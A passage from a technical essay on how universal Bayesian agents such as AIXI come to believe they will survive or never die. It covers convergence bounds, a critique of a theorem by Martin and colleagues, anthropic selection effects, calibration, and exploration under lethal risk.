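The Solomonoff bound has a short proof. Let w be the prior weight of μ_norm. By the argument behind the convergence theorem, the ratio μ_norm/ξ for a whole percept sequence never exceeds 1/w, so its logarithm is at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and a standard inequality between the two distance measures shows that each term is, on average under μ_norm, at least the squared difference d_t. The expected squared differences therefore add up to at most ln(1/w), which equals ln 2 · K(μ_norm) when w = 2^(−K(μ_norm)).

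*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) shows that when percepts are deterministic, like those of a survivor in the example, the errors themselves, and not just their squares, add up to at most ln(1/w). In the example, the error at each step is the next-step death estimate. Over an endless life these estimates add up to about 0.68, just under the bound of ln 2, or about 0.69. The bound means the agent can put its risk above 1% on at most 69 steps, and it does so only on the first 21. An AIμ agent, which knows that it lives in μ, would put its risk at 0.1 on every step, so its total would grow without limit.

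The bound on the plain sum also holds when percepts are random, although Hutter does not draw this conclusion. Under μ_norm, the expected log ratio at each step is at least −ln(1 − L_ξ), and this is at least L_ξ. So if an agent's safe counterpart has a complexity of 100 bits and the agent goes on living, the probabilities of death it estimates at each step have an expected sum of at most about 69.

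### What "with μ-probability 1" covers

Theorem 11 holds only "with μ-probability 1", which makes it nearly vacuous under a constant risk. The paper does not discuss this problem, but it follows from the paper's definitions.

A limit as t goes to infinity applies only to agents that live forever. In the 10% world, the probability of dying at exactly step k is 0.1 × 0.9^(k−1). These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent eventually dies with probability 1. Wyeth and Hutter represent a semimeasure as a probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. In this representation, μ assigns the infinite histories a total probability of zero.

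If "the agent's death estimate tends to zero with μ-probability 1" means that this happens in all but a fraction 0 of cases, the statement is false, because the agent dies in nearly all cases and its estimate then has no limit. If it means that the infinite histories on which the estimate fails to tend to zero have μ-probability zero, the statement is true, but only because all infinite histories together have μ-probability zero. The same reasoning would prove any other claim about the estimate's limit, including that it tends to 1.

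The surprising part of the theorem isn't supported even by environments where agents can live forever, such as the world with fading danger, where half of them do. If the risks along a history do not depend on the percepts, an endless life has positive probability only if the risks add up to a finite total and no step is certain death. The risks must then shrink to zero. When the risks do depend on the percepts, they still shrink to zero along all infinite histories except a set to which μ gives probability zero. So where endless survival has positive probability, the true chance of dying also goes to zero along almost all endless histories, and an agent whose estimate goes to zero is right. Martin and colleagues describe the convergence as happening "regardless of the true death-probability". This remark would be interesting if it covered an agent that becomes sure of its safety while the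 danger stays at 10%, but μ gives probability zero to living forever in that case, so a claim that holds with μ-probability one can fail there.

The repair is easy. One can state the theorem under μ_norm:

If μ is computable and the percepts come from μ_norm, then L_ξ tends to 0 with μ_norm-probability 1.

Deleting the first of the proof's four steps, which only carried the bound over from μ_norm to μ, leaves a proof of this statement. The new statement is also stronger, because any set of infinite histories with probability zero under μ_norm also has probability zero under μ.

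If the risk does not depend on the percepts, the agents that survive to step n in the risky world μ have received the same kinds of percepts, in the same proportions, as the agents in μ_norm. At every finite step, the survivors in μ therefore hold the beliefs that the theorem describes for μ_norm. In the example, all the agents that reach step 50 put their risk at 0.05%. If the risk does depend on the percepts, the match is only rough, because the survivors in μ are disproportionately those whose percepts led them through less danger.

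In the finite version, more than half of the agents in the 10% world are dead by step 7. The survivors then estimate their risk at 3.2%, about a third of its true value, but they are not convinced they are safe. Only the few agents lucky enough to survive much longer become extremely confident while the danger stays constant.

### Whether the proof needs the Solomonoff prior

Martin and colleagues remark in a footnote that the proof of Theorem 11 relies on the Solomonoff prior, and that the result therefore does not apply to AIξ in general. However, the proof seems to need only a weaker assumption.

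The prior enters only in the second step, through the Solomonoff bound. The derivation of that bound uses the weight w of μ_norm once, to cap the ratio μ_norm/ξ at 1/w, and any positive w works. Choosing w = 2^(−K(μ_norm)) makes ln(1/w) equal to ln 2 · K(μ_norm). In Poland and Hutter's general form of the bound, the expected squared errors add up to at most ln(1/w) for any class of measures or semimeasures that contains the true measure, with any positive weights. Their theorem can be applied with μ_norm as the measure that generates the percepts. The example uses two weights of 0.5 instead of a Solomonoff prior, and the death estimate still goes to zero.

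The proof does require μ_norm to be in the class. For AIXI, this follows because μ is computable. The paper assumes it for every agent just before Theorem 10, and under that assumption Theorem 11 appears to hold for AIξ too. The footnote is right in the sense that the conclusion fails for some AIξ agents, but it fails because their class lacks a safe counterpart. If an agent considers only two environments, with constant risks of 10% and 20%, surviving lowers its estimate of the risk towards 10% but never below it.

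The prior weights still control how long the learning takes. AIXI's prior limits how far the weight of μ_norm can fall below that of μ. Adding a fixed rescaling routine to a program for a computable μ gives a program for μ_norm, so μ_norm is more complex than μ by at most a constant number of bits. An arbitrary prior doesn't guarantee such a limit, and could give μ_norm a weight so small that no agent would survive long enough to come to favor μ_norm over μ.

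Small weights matter more for predictors that only approximate the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total log loss, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture, exceeds that of the exact mixture by at most η bits. For an environment with prior weight w, they bound the total expected squared error by a constant times log(1/w) + η/w. The first term is familiar, but the second can be very large when w is small, and Li and Teng show that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

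Their construction uses a history that has very low probability under the mixture but is certain in one particular environment. After that history, the predictor gives even odds for each of the next N symbols. This barely worsens its predictions on average, because the history almost never occurs under the mixture.

A long life can be such a history. Li and Teng work with proper measures, so death has to be a percept here, as in the death-state version of an environment. Suppose that the safe counterpart has a prior weight of about one in a million (2^(−20)), and the rest is on the 10% world. The exact mixture initially gives a probability of about one in a million to a life that reaches step 200. By that step, it gives a probability close to 1 that the agent is safe. With η = 0.01, an approximate predictor could still give a 50% chance of death at each of the next 10,000 steps or so. The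 bound is finite, so even this predictor's estimated chance of death must eventually fall toward zero. But in the worst case, a predictor can fit the mixture closely on average without matching its rising probability of survival on any useful timescale. Averaged over environments according to the prior, the extra error is only of the order of η, so this would not happen in most environments.

### The belief in never dying

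An agent that thinks it is unlikely to die at the next step holds a much weaker belief than one that thinks it will live forever. A person may think they are very unlikely to die today and still have no doubt that they will die eventually.

The belief in never dying has an exact meaning in the distribution of Wyeth and Hutter, where it is the probability that the agent's mixture gives to all infinite histories together, with the agent's policy held fixed. An agent that never dies is certainly alive at step t. The definition of conditional probability therefore gives

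P(never die | alive at t) = P(never die) / P(alive at t)

The numerator, P(never die), is fixed, and the denominator, P(alive at t), never rises as t grows because a dead agent stays dead. So if the numerator is positive, the belief in never dying cannot fall, and it rises whenever the agent survives a step that it considered risky. The belief tends to 1 because P(alive at t) falls towards P(never die). In the example, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator after 10 steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^10 = 0.674, which gives a belief of 74%.

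The condition that the numerator is positive matters because some agents don't meet it. An AIμ agent in the 10% world gives probability zero to living forever, however long it has lived. More surprisingly, an agent can keep that probability at zero forever even as its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step approaches zero. Hutter discusses this in the setting of a classic puzzle about confirmation, in which every raven observed so far is black. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated such cases by assuming that each observation succeeds with the same unknown probability θ, and spreading his belief evenly over all values of θ between 0 and 1. After n successes in a row, his rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next observation fails. Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, and put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

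On the same assumptions, however, the probability of k further successes is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which goes to zero as k grows. No number of sunrises or black ravens supports the claim that there will never be an exception, because the prior gives the exact value θ = 1 zero probability. Hutter fixes this by putting half of the prior belief on exactly θ = 1 and spreading the other half evenly. The probability that the next observation fails is then 1/(n + 2)², and the probability that none ever fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

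If θ is the agent's chance of surviving each step, the two priors give these beliefs:

| Steps survived | Even prior: next-step death estimate | Even prior: belief in never dying | Half on θ = 1: next-step death estimate | Half on θ = 1: belief in never dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0 | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 0 | 0.04% | 98.1% |

AIXI resembles the agent with half of its prior on θ = 1. AIXI's class of environments includes safe ones, each with a positive weight, so the mixture gives a positive probability to never dying, whatever the agent does. This probability may be small at the start, but it will come close to 1 if the agent survives long enough.

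However, the formula for P(never die | alive at t) averages over histories, so it gives the belief of an agent that knows only that it is alive at step t. A real history also contains percepts, and some of them, such as a gauge showing falling oil pressure, can lower the belief in never dying even though the agent has survived another step. At each step, the new belief equals the old one divided by 1 − L_ξ only on average over the possible percepts, weighted by the probabilities the agent gives them if it survives. In the example only one percept is possible, so no averaging is needed and the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 at the first step.

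Lévy's zero-one law describes how a belief changes over the long run of a single history. Suppose an observer keeps updating the probability of an event that the whole history settles. With probability 1, the observer's probability tends to 1 if the event is true and to 0 if it is false. Applied to the event that the agent never dies, the law implies that on an infinite history the agent's belief in never dying tends to 1, however often evidence lowers it along the way. The possible exceptions are histories that together have probability zero under the agent's own mixture.

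Unlike the earlier qualification "with μ-probability 1", the qualification "probability zero under the mixture" is harmless. The mixture gives every set of histories at least w times the probability that μ_norm gives it, with w > 0, so any set with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under μ_norm. Therefore, if the percepts come from μ_norm, the agent's belief in never dying tends to 1 with μ_norm-probability 1.

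This gives a second proof of the repaired Theorem 11. The probability of dying at the next step cannot exceed the probability of ever dying, so if the belief in never dying tends to 1, the next-step death estimate must tend to 0. The converse is false, because under Laplace's even prior the next-step estimate tends to 0 but the belief in never dying does not tend to 1. Like the original theorem, the argument covers only the actions the agent actually takes, and the agent may still expect that it would die if it acted differently.

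The agent's belief about living forever is also further from the truth than its belief about the next step. After 50 steps in the 10% world, the agent underestimates its risk of dying on the next step by a factor of about 200. It puts its chance of living forever at 99.5%, although the true chance is still exactly zero.

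## The assumptions behind the result, tested one by one

The agent in the 10% world ends up 99.5% sure of living forever partly because it initially gave 50% probability to a safe environment consistent with everything it would perceive, and partly because it treated its own survival as evidence. An agent with a different class of environments, or a different way of interpreting its survival, could live the same life and reach quite different beliefs.

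### The class contains the normalised counterpart

Martin and colleagues assume that if the true environment μ is risky, the agent's class also contains μ's normalised counterpart, μ_norm. They consider this mild for AIXI. They are right if μ is computable and never makes death certain, because a program can then rescale μ's predictions to compute μ_norm, and AIXI's class contains every computable proper measure.

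The rescaling fails where death is certain, because it would have to divide by 0. Martin and colleagues have such a case in their own paper: an environment with an action like jumping off a cliff, which leaves no percept to rescale. A slightly different safe environment avoids the problem. If there are m possible percepts, one can share out the missing probability evenly among them:

μ*(e | h, a) = μ(e | h, a) + L_μ(h, a) / m

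These probabilities always add up to 1 and are computable whenever μ is. Each is at least as high as the corresponding probability under μ, so survival can never raise the weight of μ relative to μ*. The proof of Theorem 11 therefore works for any computable μ with μ* in place of μ_norm, even where μ makes death certain.

Incomputable environments are a harder case. AIXI's class also contains environments that a program can only approximate from below, and some of these have no normalised counterpart in the class. One example is the universal mixture for predicting sequences. It belongs to the class it averages over, as Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, but its normalised version does not.

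Any proper measure that a program can approximate from below is computable. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to 1, so once the rising estimates add up to 0.999, none of them can be more than 0.001 too low. But the normalised mixture is not computable. Given any computable measure over bits, a program can build a sequence by always picking a next bit to which the measure gives a probability of at most 0.6. The measure then gives the first n bits a probability of at most 0.6^n. The mixture's probability for them never falls below some fixed positive number, because its class includes the program that builds the sequence. Normalising the mixture only raises its probabilities, so the normalised mixture differs from every computable measure, and the class cannot contain it.

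Even without the exact counterpart, an agent's estimated probability of dying at the next step goes to zero if some computable safe environment fits the percepts it receives. In the example with a single percept, an environment that produces the same percept forever meets this condition, even if the real danger follows a schedule that no program could compute.

A hand-picked class can fail more simply. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, studies the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer they have lasted. He shows that this tendency can arise when the risk is constant but unknown, but that it fades in the long run if all the possible risks lie above some positive minimum. It would therefore fade for an agent that considers only constant risks of 10% and 20%.

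### What the deaths of others can show

An agent can learn about its own mortality by watching other agents die, but these observations don't favour μ over μ_norm. Normalisation rescales all of μ's probabilities at a step by the same factor, so, given that the agent survives the step, μ and μ_norm assign the same probability to everything it might perceive, including the deaths of others.

Suppose a robot works alongside many others and can tell from its percepts when one of them fails. It considers three hypotheses. Under "safe for all", no robot ever fails. Under "dangerous for all", each robot has a 10% risk of failing at every step. Under "exempt", each of the others has that risk, but the robot has none. "Exempt" is the normalised counterpart of "dangerous for all". The robot puts half its prior on "safe for all" and divides the rest so that "exempt" has 1/1,024 of the weight of "dangerous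 for all", as it would if "exempt" were ten bits more complex.

The robot initially puts its chance of dying at the next step at 5%. If another robot fails at the first step, this refutes "safe for all", and the estimate rises to 10%. But when the robot survives that step itself, the odds of "exempt" against "dangerous for all" rise from 1/1,024 to 1/922, however many of the other robots failed. Each further step it survives raises the odds by the same factor. After 66 steps, the two hypotheses are about equally likely and the death estimate is down to 4.9%, even if hundreds of other robots have failed.

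Ord remarks that someone who has seen a human mortality table based on millions of lifespans learns very little from one more person's survival. This is true if the reasoner's hypotheses all treat that person like everyone else. But AIXI's class also contains hypotheses that make an exception for the agent, and no amount of data about others counts against them.

Only the prior counts against such a hypothesis. In the example, the robot starts to take its exemption seriously once its survival under "dangerous for all" is about as improbable as the exemption seemed at the start, roughly one in a thousand. This isn't obviously unreasonable. Someone who had survived 66 games of chance, each with a 10% risk of death, might well suspect that the games were rigged in their favour. Oddly, though, AIXI's prior penalises the exemption by the same small amount however large the population in which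 the agent would be the sole exception.

### Safety has positive prior weight

If an agent starts with Laplace's uniform prior over constant chances of survival, its estimated probability of dying at the next step approaches zero as it keeps surviving, but the probability it assigns to never dying stays at zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses this as the "zero prior problem", in which no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

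The agent can become confident of something very close to safety. Under the even prior, Hutter computes the probability that the chance of survival is at least 1 − ε as

1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1)

After surviving 5,000 steps, the agent is 99.3% sure that its risk of dying is no more than one in a thousand per step. It is also still certain that it will die eventually. These beliefs are consistent because even a tiny risk, if it stays constant, will eventually kill the agent.

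The difference matters to an agent that plans far ahead. Suppose it has survived 1,000 steps and estimates its chance of reaching step 1,000,000. Under the even prior, the probability is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%. If the agent instead put half of its prior on perfect safety and spread the rest evenly, as Hutter suggests, the probability is 99.9%. Both agents think they will very probably survive the next step, with the first putting its chance of death at about one in a thousand and the second at about one in a million.

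The gap comes from how fast the death estimates shrink. Under the even prior, the estimates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the predicted chance of surviving t steps is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero as t grows. With half of the prior on safety, the estimates are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the predicted chance of survival approaches 1/2. At every step, this agent therefore makes the same predictions as an agent that knows it lives in a world where danger fades and half of all agents live forever.

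The argument works even if the prior gives no weight to a world without danger, as long as it gives positive weight to one where the danger fades fast enough. Ord notes that if a hazard falls fast enough for its total to stay bounded, an object has some chance of lasting forever, and this chance grows with the object's age.

Other priors over a constant risk of death give different estimates. Hutter discusses a family of priors with a parameter α, for which the estimated probability of dying at the next step, after surviving t steps, is α/(t + 2α). Laplace's uniform prior has α = 1, the Jeffreys prior has α = 1/2, and the Haldane prior has α = 0.

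| Prior over the constant chance of survival | Next-step death estimate after 10 steps | Belief in never dying after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Even (α = 1) | 8.3% | 0 |
| Jeffreys (α = 1/2) | 4.5% | 0 |
| Haldane (α = 0) | 0 | 100% |
| Half on perfect safety, the rest even | 0.7% | 91.7% |

With Haldane's prior, which is not a proper probability distribution, an agent would become certain of its immortality after a single step. Hutter rightly calls this unacceptably overconfident. His solution gives positive weight to every computable value of the parameter, with more weight for simpler values. Perfect safety is one of the simplest possible values, so AIXI gives it a lot of weight.

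One can question whether an agent should give any prior weight to living forever. A person who thinks that every machine eventually wears out might give it none, and would then be right to remain certain of death. The usual reply, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* makes, is that only the impossible deserves a prior of zero. If an endless stream of percepts is merely very unlikely, it should start with a small positive weight, which is all the argument requires. By the same reasoning, the agent should also give positive weight to hypotheses on which it dies at some particular moment.

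### No hypothesis predicts a dated death

In the examples so far, the danger under every risky hypothesis stayed constant or faded. Suppose instead that the agent gives equal weight to three hypotheses: it is safe, it has a 10% risk of death at every step, or it is safe until step 20 and then certain to die. As before, it receives the same percept at every step while it lives.

| Step about to be taken | Next-step death estimate | Belief in never dying |
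|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 11 | 1.5% | 43% |
| 19 | 0.7% | 46.5% |
| 20 | 47% | 46.8% |
| 21 | 1.1% | 89% |
| 41 | 0.15% | 98.5% |

For 19 steps, the agent cannot learn from surviving whether it is safe or doomed at step 20, since both hypotheses predict survival with certainty. Both gain weight at the expense of the 10% hypothesis. The death estimate then jumps from 0.7% to 47%. Surviving step 20 rules out the dated death, and the estimate falls to 1.1%. This is still higher than before step 19, because the 10% hypothesis now has a larger share of the remaining weight. The agent's belief that it will never die rises throughout.

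Martin and colleagues therefore claim more in their abstract than their theorems establish. If they mean that the agent's belief that it will survive the next step keeps growing, the example refutes the claim. Theorems 10 and 11 allow a sudden leap because they concern only the ratio of two weights and the long-run limit. The abstract's wording is a much better description of the agent's belief that it will never die, at least for an agent that learns only that it is alive.

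For every step that can be named, AIXI's class includes an environment in which the agent dies at that step. Once the agent has come to favour the safe world, its estimated chance of dying rises by about 0.1 percentage points at a step that takes ten more bits to name than the safe world takes to describe. If the step takes twenty more bits, the rise is about one in a million. AIXI's estimate therefore never settles into a smooth decline, but the rises must shrink towards zero. In the example, the agent's prior for the safe world is 1/3, so its estimated chances of surviving each step must multiply to 1/3 over an endless life. Two steps with a 47% chance of death each would bring the product down to about 0.28, so there can be only one such step.

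### When the death estimate does fall steadily

Engineers met a similar question when they studied how machines fail. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, reprinted from 1963) examines the air conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. In the pooled data, the systems seemed to become less likely to fail the longer they had been running. Each airplane's system had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed between airplanes. The systems with high rates failed early, so those still running were increasingly the ones with low rates.

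Proschan relied on a general theorem that the failure rate of a mixture never rises if none of its components' failure rates ever rises. A universal agent's hypotheses can take the place of Proschan's airplanes. Ord stresses that the mathematics is the same whether the mixture is a real population or one observer's uncertainty about a single object. His example is a radioactive particle of unknown half-life. The particle does not change over time, but an observer who sees it survive has reason to raise their estimate of its remaining lifetime.

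For an agent whose percepts reveal nothing beyond its being alive, the size of the fall is easy to work out. Let L be the current death estimate and Var the variance of the risk across the agent's hypotheses, weighted by its current belief in each. If every hypothesis has a constant risk, then after one more survived step

new estimate = L − Var / (1 − L)

With equal weights on risks of 0 and 10%, L is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0025, so surviving lowers the estimate from 5% to about 4.74%. The agent learns more from surviving when its hypotheses assign more widely differing risks. When they all assign the same risk, the variance is zero and the agent learns nothing from surviving, which is why AIμ's estimate never changes.

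If the risks change from step to step, the change in the estimate also includes the average change in risk, weighted by the agent's belief after the step. The estimate falls only if the average rise in risk is smaller than Var/(1 − L). At step 20 in the dated-death example, one hypothesis goes from no risk to certain death, and Var/(1 − L) is too small to offset the increase.

Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, prove the equivalent condition for two kinds of item in continuous time. Their examples show that a mixture's failure rate can fall even when most of its items wear out with age. In one, 70% of the items wear out and 30% have a low constant failure rate. The mixture's failure rate begins to fall when just over half of the ageing items are still working. In another, 95% of the items have a failure rate that grows exponentially,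 and the mixture's rate falls almost from the start.

Human death rates eventually rise with age. Richmond and Roehner (2015), in *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law*, report that the death rate doubles about every ten years after age 35, and that this pattern continues past 100. In early life, however, the death rate falls. A model that the demographer Siler published in 1979 covers both periods by adding together a hazard that falls from birth, a constant hazard, and one that rises exponentially with age. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) explains the falling hazard the way Proschan explained his airplane data. Each individual carries some number of "clocks", any of which can cause death at the same constant rate. An individual's hazard from the clocks never declines, but individuals with many clocks tend to die first, so the average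 hazard among the survivors falls.

Ord finds that uncertainty about the scale of a hazard can outweigh a hazard that grows as a power of time, even a high power, but not one that grows exponentially. Gurland and Sethuraman's second example does not contradict this, because 5% of their items do not age at all, and these make up nearly all of the late survivors. Ord's calculation includes no such possibility of a hazard without ageing.

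A universal agent is in the situation that Gurland and Sethuraman studied, because its class always includes some hypotheses without ageing. Suppose a 35-year-old agent is 99.9% confident that it ages like a human, with an annual death rate that starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years, and assigns the remaining 0.1% probability to being safe. Its estimated death rate rises for 85 years.

| Age | Estimated annual death rate | Belief in never dying |
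|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 120 | 31% | 15% |
| 130 | 2% | 97% |

Only about one in 200 agents that really age in this way would reach 120, roughly the age at which the estimate peaks. For nearly all of its likely lifespan, such an agent's estimated risk of dying within the next year would keep rising. The limit theorem still holds, but it describes an agent that has lived past any reasonable forecast of its death.

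### One's own survival counts as evidence

In all these calculations, the agent learns from the fact that it is alive. But it could never have observed that it was dead, which is the selection effect that Martin and colleagues point to. Philosophers disagree about whether such an observation can be evidence of anything.

The standard example comes from the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. They all fire, and he finds himself alive. He has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed any other outcome.

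Elliott Sober has argued that the prisoner's survival gives him no evidence about whether the marksmen meant to miss. In his view, we have to compare the hypotheses in light of how the evidence was obtained, and the prisoner could only obtain evidence by being alive. Given that he can observe anything, the probability that he finds himself alive is 1 on both hypotheses, so his observation favours neither. A bystander could have seen the prisoner dead, and so can treat his survival as evidence that the marksmen meant to miss.

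Jonathan Weisberg replied that Sober is confused about which information belongs in the background. When comparing hypotheses, we can take something for granted only if the hypotheses don't differ on it. Before the shots, the prisoner did not know he would survive, and his survival was much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. If he takes his survival for granted, he ignores the evidence he was supposed to assess.

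For a universal agent, the two sides of the dispute differ by one factor in the update rule. The standard rule multiplies the weight of each environment ν by ν(e | h, a), which includes the chance of surviving to receive the percept. On Sober's view, the agent would divide this by 1 − L_ν(h, a), and so count only how well ν predicted the percept *given* survival. But μ and μ_norm make identical predictions given survival, so the ratio of their weights would never change. Theorem 10 would then hold only trivially, since a constant ratio never rises. In the 10% example, the agent would stay at even odds and assign a 5% chance to death at every step for as long as it lived.

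If 1,000 agents start in each world, about 1,005 in total are still alive after 50 steps, and their average risk at the next step is 0.05%. The standard rule gives exactly this figure, while the rule that ignores survival gives an estimate that is too high by a factor of about 100. The agent also resembles the prisoner in the respect that matters to Weisberg's reply, because it had a definite prior before it faced any danger and could have worked out in advance what to believe if it survived.

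### The anthropic shadow

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom raised a related worry about humanity in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Humans cannot find in their past a catastrophe that wiped them out or prevented them from evolving. The record of past catastrophes might therefore make such events look rarer than they are, and estimates based on it might be too low.

Suppose a catastrophe happens with probability 10% per century and half of all catastrophes kill everyone. Among the worlds that survive a given century, the proportion that had a catastrophe is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. Survivors who estimated the rate by counting past catastrophes would therefore get about half the true value. If every catastrophe were fatal, survivors would have no catastrophes on record, whatever the true rate was. The universal agent is in the same position, since it has never observed its own death.

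The EA Forum's *anthropic shadow* page collects a series of replies to the idea, including the 2022 essay *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also argues that these unobservable histories do not bias estimates of catastrophic risk the way survivorship bias would.

The arithmetic supports the critics, provided that survival counts as evidence. Let p be the unknown chance of a catastrophe per century and q the known proportion of catastrophes that are fatal. The probability that a world survives n centuries with exactly k catastrophes is proportional to

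(p(1 − q))^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

The factor (1 − q)^k is the same for every value of p, so it cancels when comparing rates. This leaves p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), the same expression as for an observer whom no catastrophe could kill. Survivors have, on average, seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate would predict, but a high rate also made their survival less likely, and the two effects cancel exactly.

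For instance, take 1,000 worlds with a 10% chance of catastrophe per century and 1,000 with a 2% chance, and let half of all catastrophes be fatal. After 20 centuries, about 135 of the higher-rate worlds and 136 of the lower-rate worlds have survived with exactly one catastrophe in their record. People who know only that they live in one of these 271 worlds should consider the two rates about equally likely. If they treated their survival as given and corrected for the shadow, they would wrongly favour the higher rate by more than two to one.

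The count settles the question only for someone who accepts it as the right count. Humanity has no prior from before it existed, so the universal agent resembles the prisoner more closely than humanity does, and a follower of Sober might still insist on treating human survival as background knowledge rather than evidence. That choice doesn't arise for AIXI, because its update rule already treats survival as evidence.

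### Right on average, wrong where it matters

Survivors in the 10% world are badly mistaken even if the update is correct, because the agent's estimates are calibrated on average over its prior, not necessarily within each world. We can see this by adding up each agent's next-step death estimates over its whole life. The total for a group of agents is the number of deaths the estimates imply.

| | Actual deaths | Deaths implied by the agents' estimates |
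|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents in the 10% world | 1,000 | about 317 |
| 1,000 agents in the safe world | 0 | about 683 |
| All 2,000 agents | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Agents in the safe world overestimate their risk of death, and this exactly offsets the underestimate made by the agents that die. No agent can estimate the risk better from the evidence it has, because survivors in both worlds have perceived the same things.

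Ord makes a similar distinction between calibration and accuracy. Suppose we estimate each person's remaining lifespan once in every year of their life, and the estimate is always their current age. Half of the estimates will be too low and half too high, whatever the distribution of lifespans. But this is a terrible way to forecast human lifespans, because it gives small children a few more years to live and ninety-year-olds another ninety. A mortality table is just as well calibrated and far more accurate.

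For the universal agent, even the calibration depends on the prior. It holds if safe and risky worlds occur as often as the agent's starting weights imply, but AIXI bases its weights on the complexity of programs, not on data about how common risky worlds are. Suppose nine worlds in ten are risky but the agent starts at even odds. After 50 steps, about 46 of 9,000 agents in risky worlds are still alive, along with all 1,000 agents in safe worlds. The survivors' true average risk at the next step is then 0.44%, almost nine times what they believe.

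The average doesn't help an engineer who knows that a machine runs a 10% risk of death at every step, because every copy of the agent she builds goes into the risky world. Over their lives, the copies will expect about a third as many deaths as actually occur, and those that live longest will be the most confident of surviving.

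## What the agent believes about risks it never takes

Surviving makes the agent more confident only about actions it actually takes. Martin and colleagues show this with an agent that has two actions. Action a is always safe and returns the percept e, while action a′ means jumping off a cliff to certain death. If the agent always chooses a, its history is a e a e a e …, and the true environment μ loses no probability at any step. The agent never survives a danger, so it never gets the evidence against μ that survivors get.

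Suppose the agent considers only μ and a safe twin of μ, in which a jumper lands unharmed and receives e. It starts with 60% of its belief on μ. In both environments the safe action always produces e, so receiving e leaves the weights unchanged. After a million safe steps, the agent still assigns zero probability to dying on the next step if it takes the safe action, and 60% if it jumps. Martin and colleagues say that the agent learns that it will live forever, but not that it is immortal. It could learn that it is immortal only by jumping and surviving.

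AIXI's belief that the jump is fatal can change even if it never jumps, because percepts on the safe path can still provide evidence about cliffs. If the agent sees rocks shatter at the bottom, environments in which falling things break will gain weight. But for every environment that fits these percepts and makes the jump fatal, AIXI's class contains another that fits them equally well and makes the jump harmless. The ratio between the weights of those two environments stays at its prior value as long as the agent stays on the safe path.

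### How belief and behaviour reinforce each other

Martin and colleagues assume that AIXI will never jump off the cliff. That is reasonable if the agent knows the jump is fatal, but an agent that is unsure might jump or not, and its choice determines what it can learn afterwards. A small example, not taken from any of the papers, shows how.

At each step the agent can play safe, for a reward of 0.5, or gamble, for a reward of 1. It considers two worlds. In the harmless world, gambling never kills. In the dangerous world, each gamble has a 20% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. Death is worth 0, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total discounted reward V of always doing the same thing is then:

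- playing safe: V = 0.5 + 0.9 · V, so V = 5
- gambling in the harmless world: V = 1 + 0.9 · V, so V = 10
- gambling in the dangerous world: V = 0.8 · (1 + 0.9 · V), so V ≈ 2.86

If the agent gives the dangerous world a weight of w, always gambling is worth about 10 − 7.14 · w. This is more than the 5 it gets from always playing safe when w is below 0.7, so the agent gambles below 0.7 and plays safe above it. Mixing the two actions doesn't help. The agent learns nothing from a safe step, so if playing safe is best now, it will still be best at the next step. Surviving a gamble lowers w, so an agent that had reason to gamble once has even more reason to gamble again.

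| Starting weight on danger | What the agent does | In the harmless world | In the dangerous world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Always plays safe | Gets 5, half of what it could have had | Gets 5, the best possible |
| 0.65 | Always gambles | Gets 10, the best possible | Gets 2.86 on average, and dies on its fifth gamble on average |

The cautious agent keeps its weight of 0.75 on danger for as long as it lives, whichever world it is in. If the other agent survives ten gambles, its weight on danger falls to 0.17, though in the dangerous world only 11% of such agents survive that many. The two agents started with similar beliefs, but on either side of a threshold, and neither will ever perceive anything that makes it change its policy.

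The threshold depends on how heavily the agent weights future rewards. It falls to about 0.52 if the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9. If the factor is below 0.75, the agent gambles even when it is certain of the danger, because it gives little weight to the rewards it would lose by dying.

An agent can also stop exploring where there is no danger. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of 1/2 that this step never comes. At the start, trying the second action is worthwhile. On a scale where a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, a plan that includes one immediate try is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets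 nothing, the probability that the reward never comes is then at least 102/103, and another try would be worth at most about 0.455. The agent never tries again, even if the reward would have started at step 101.

### Priors that punish every deviation

An untested threat can control almost everything an agent does. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any computable policy π, however foolish, and any small number ε > 0. They then add an environment ν to AIXI's ordinary mixture ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. If the agent ever takes an action that π would not take, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". When rewards lie between 0 and 1, hell is exactly as bad as death. The new mixture is

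ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

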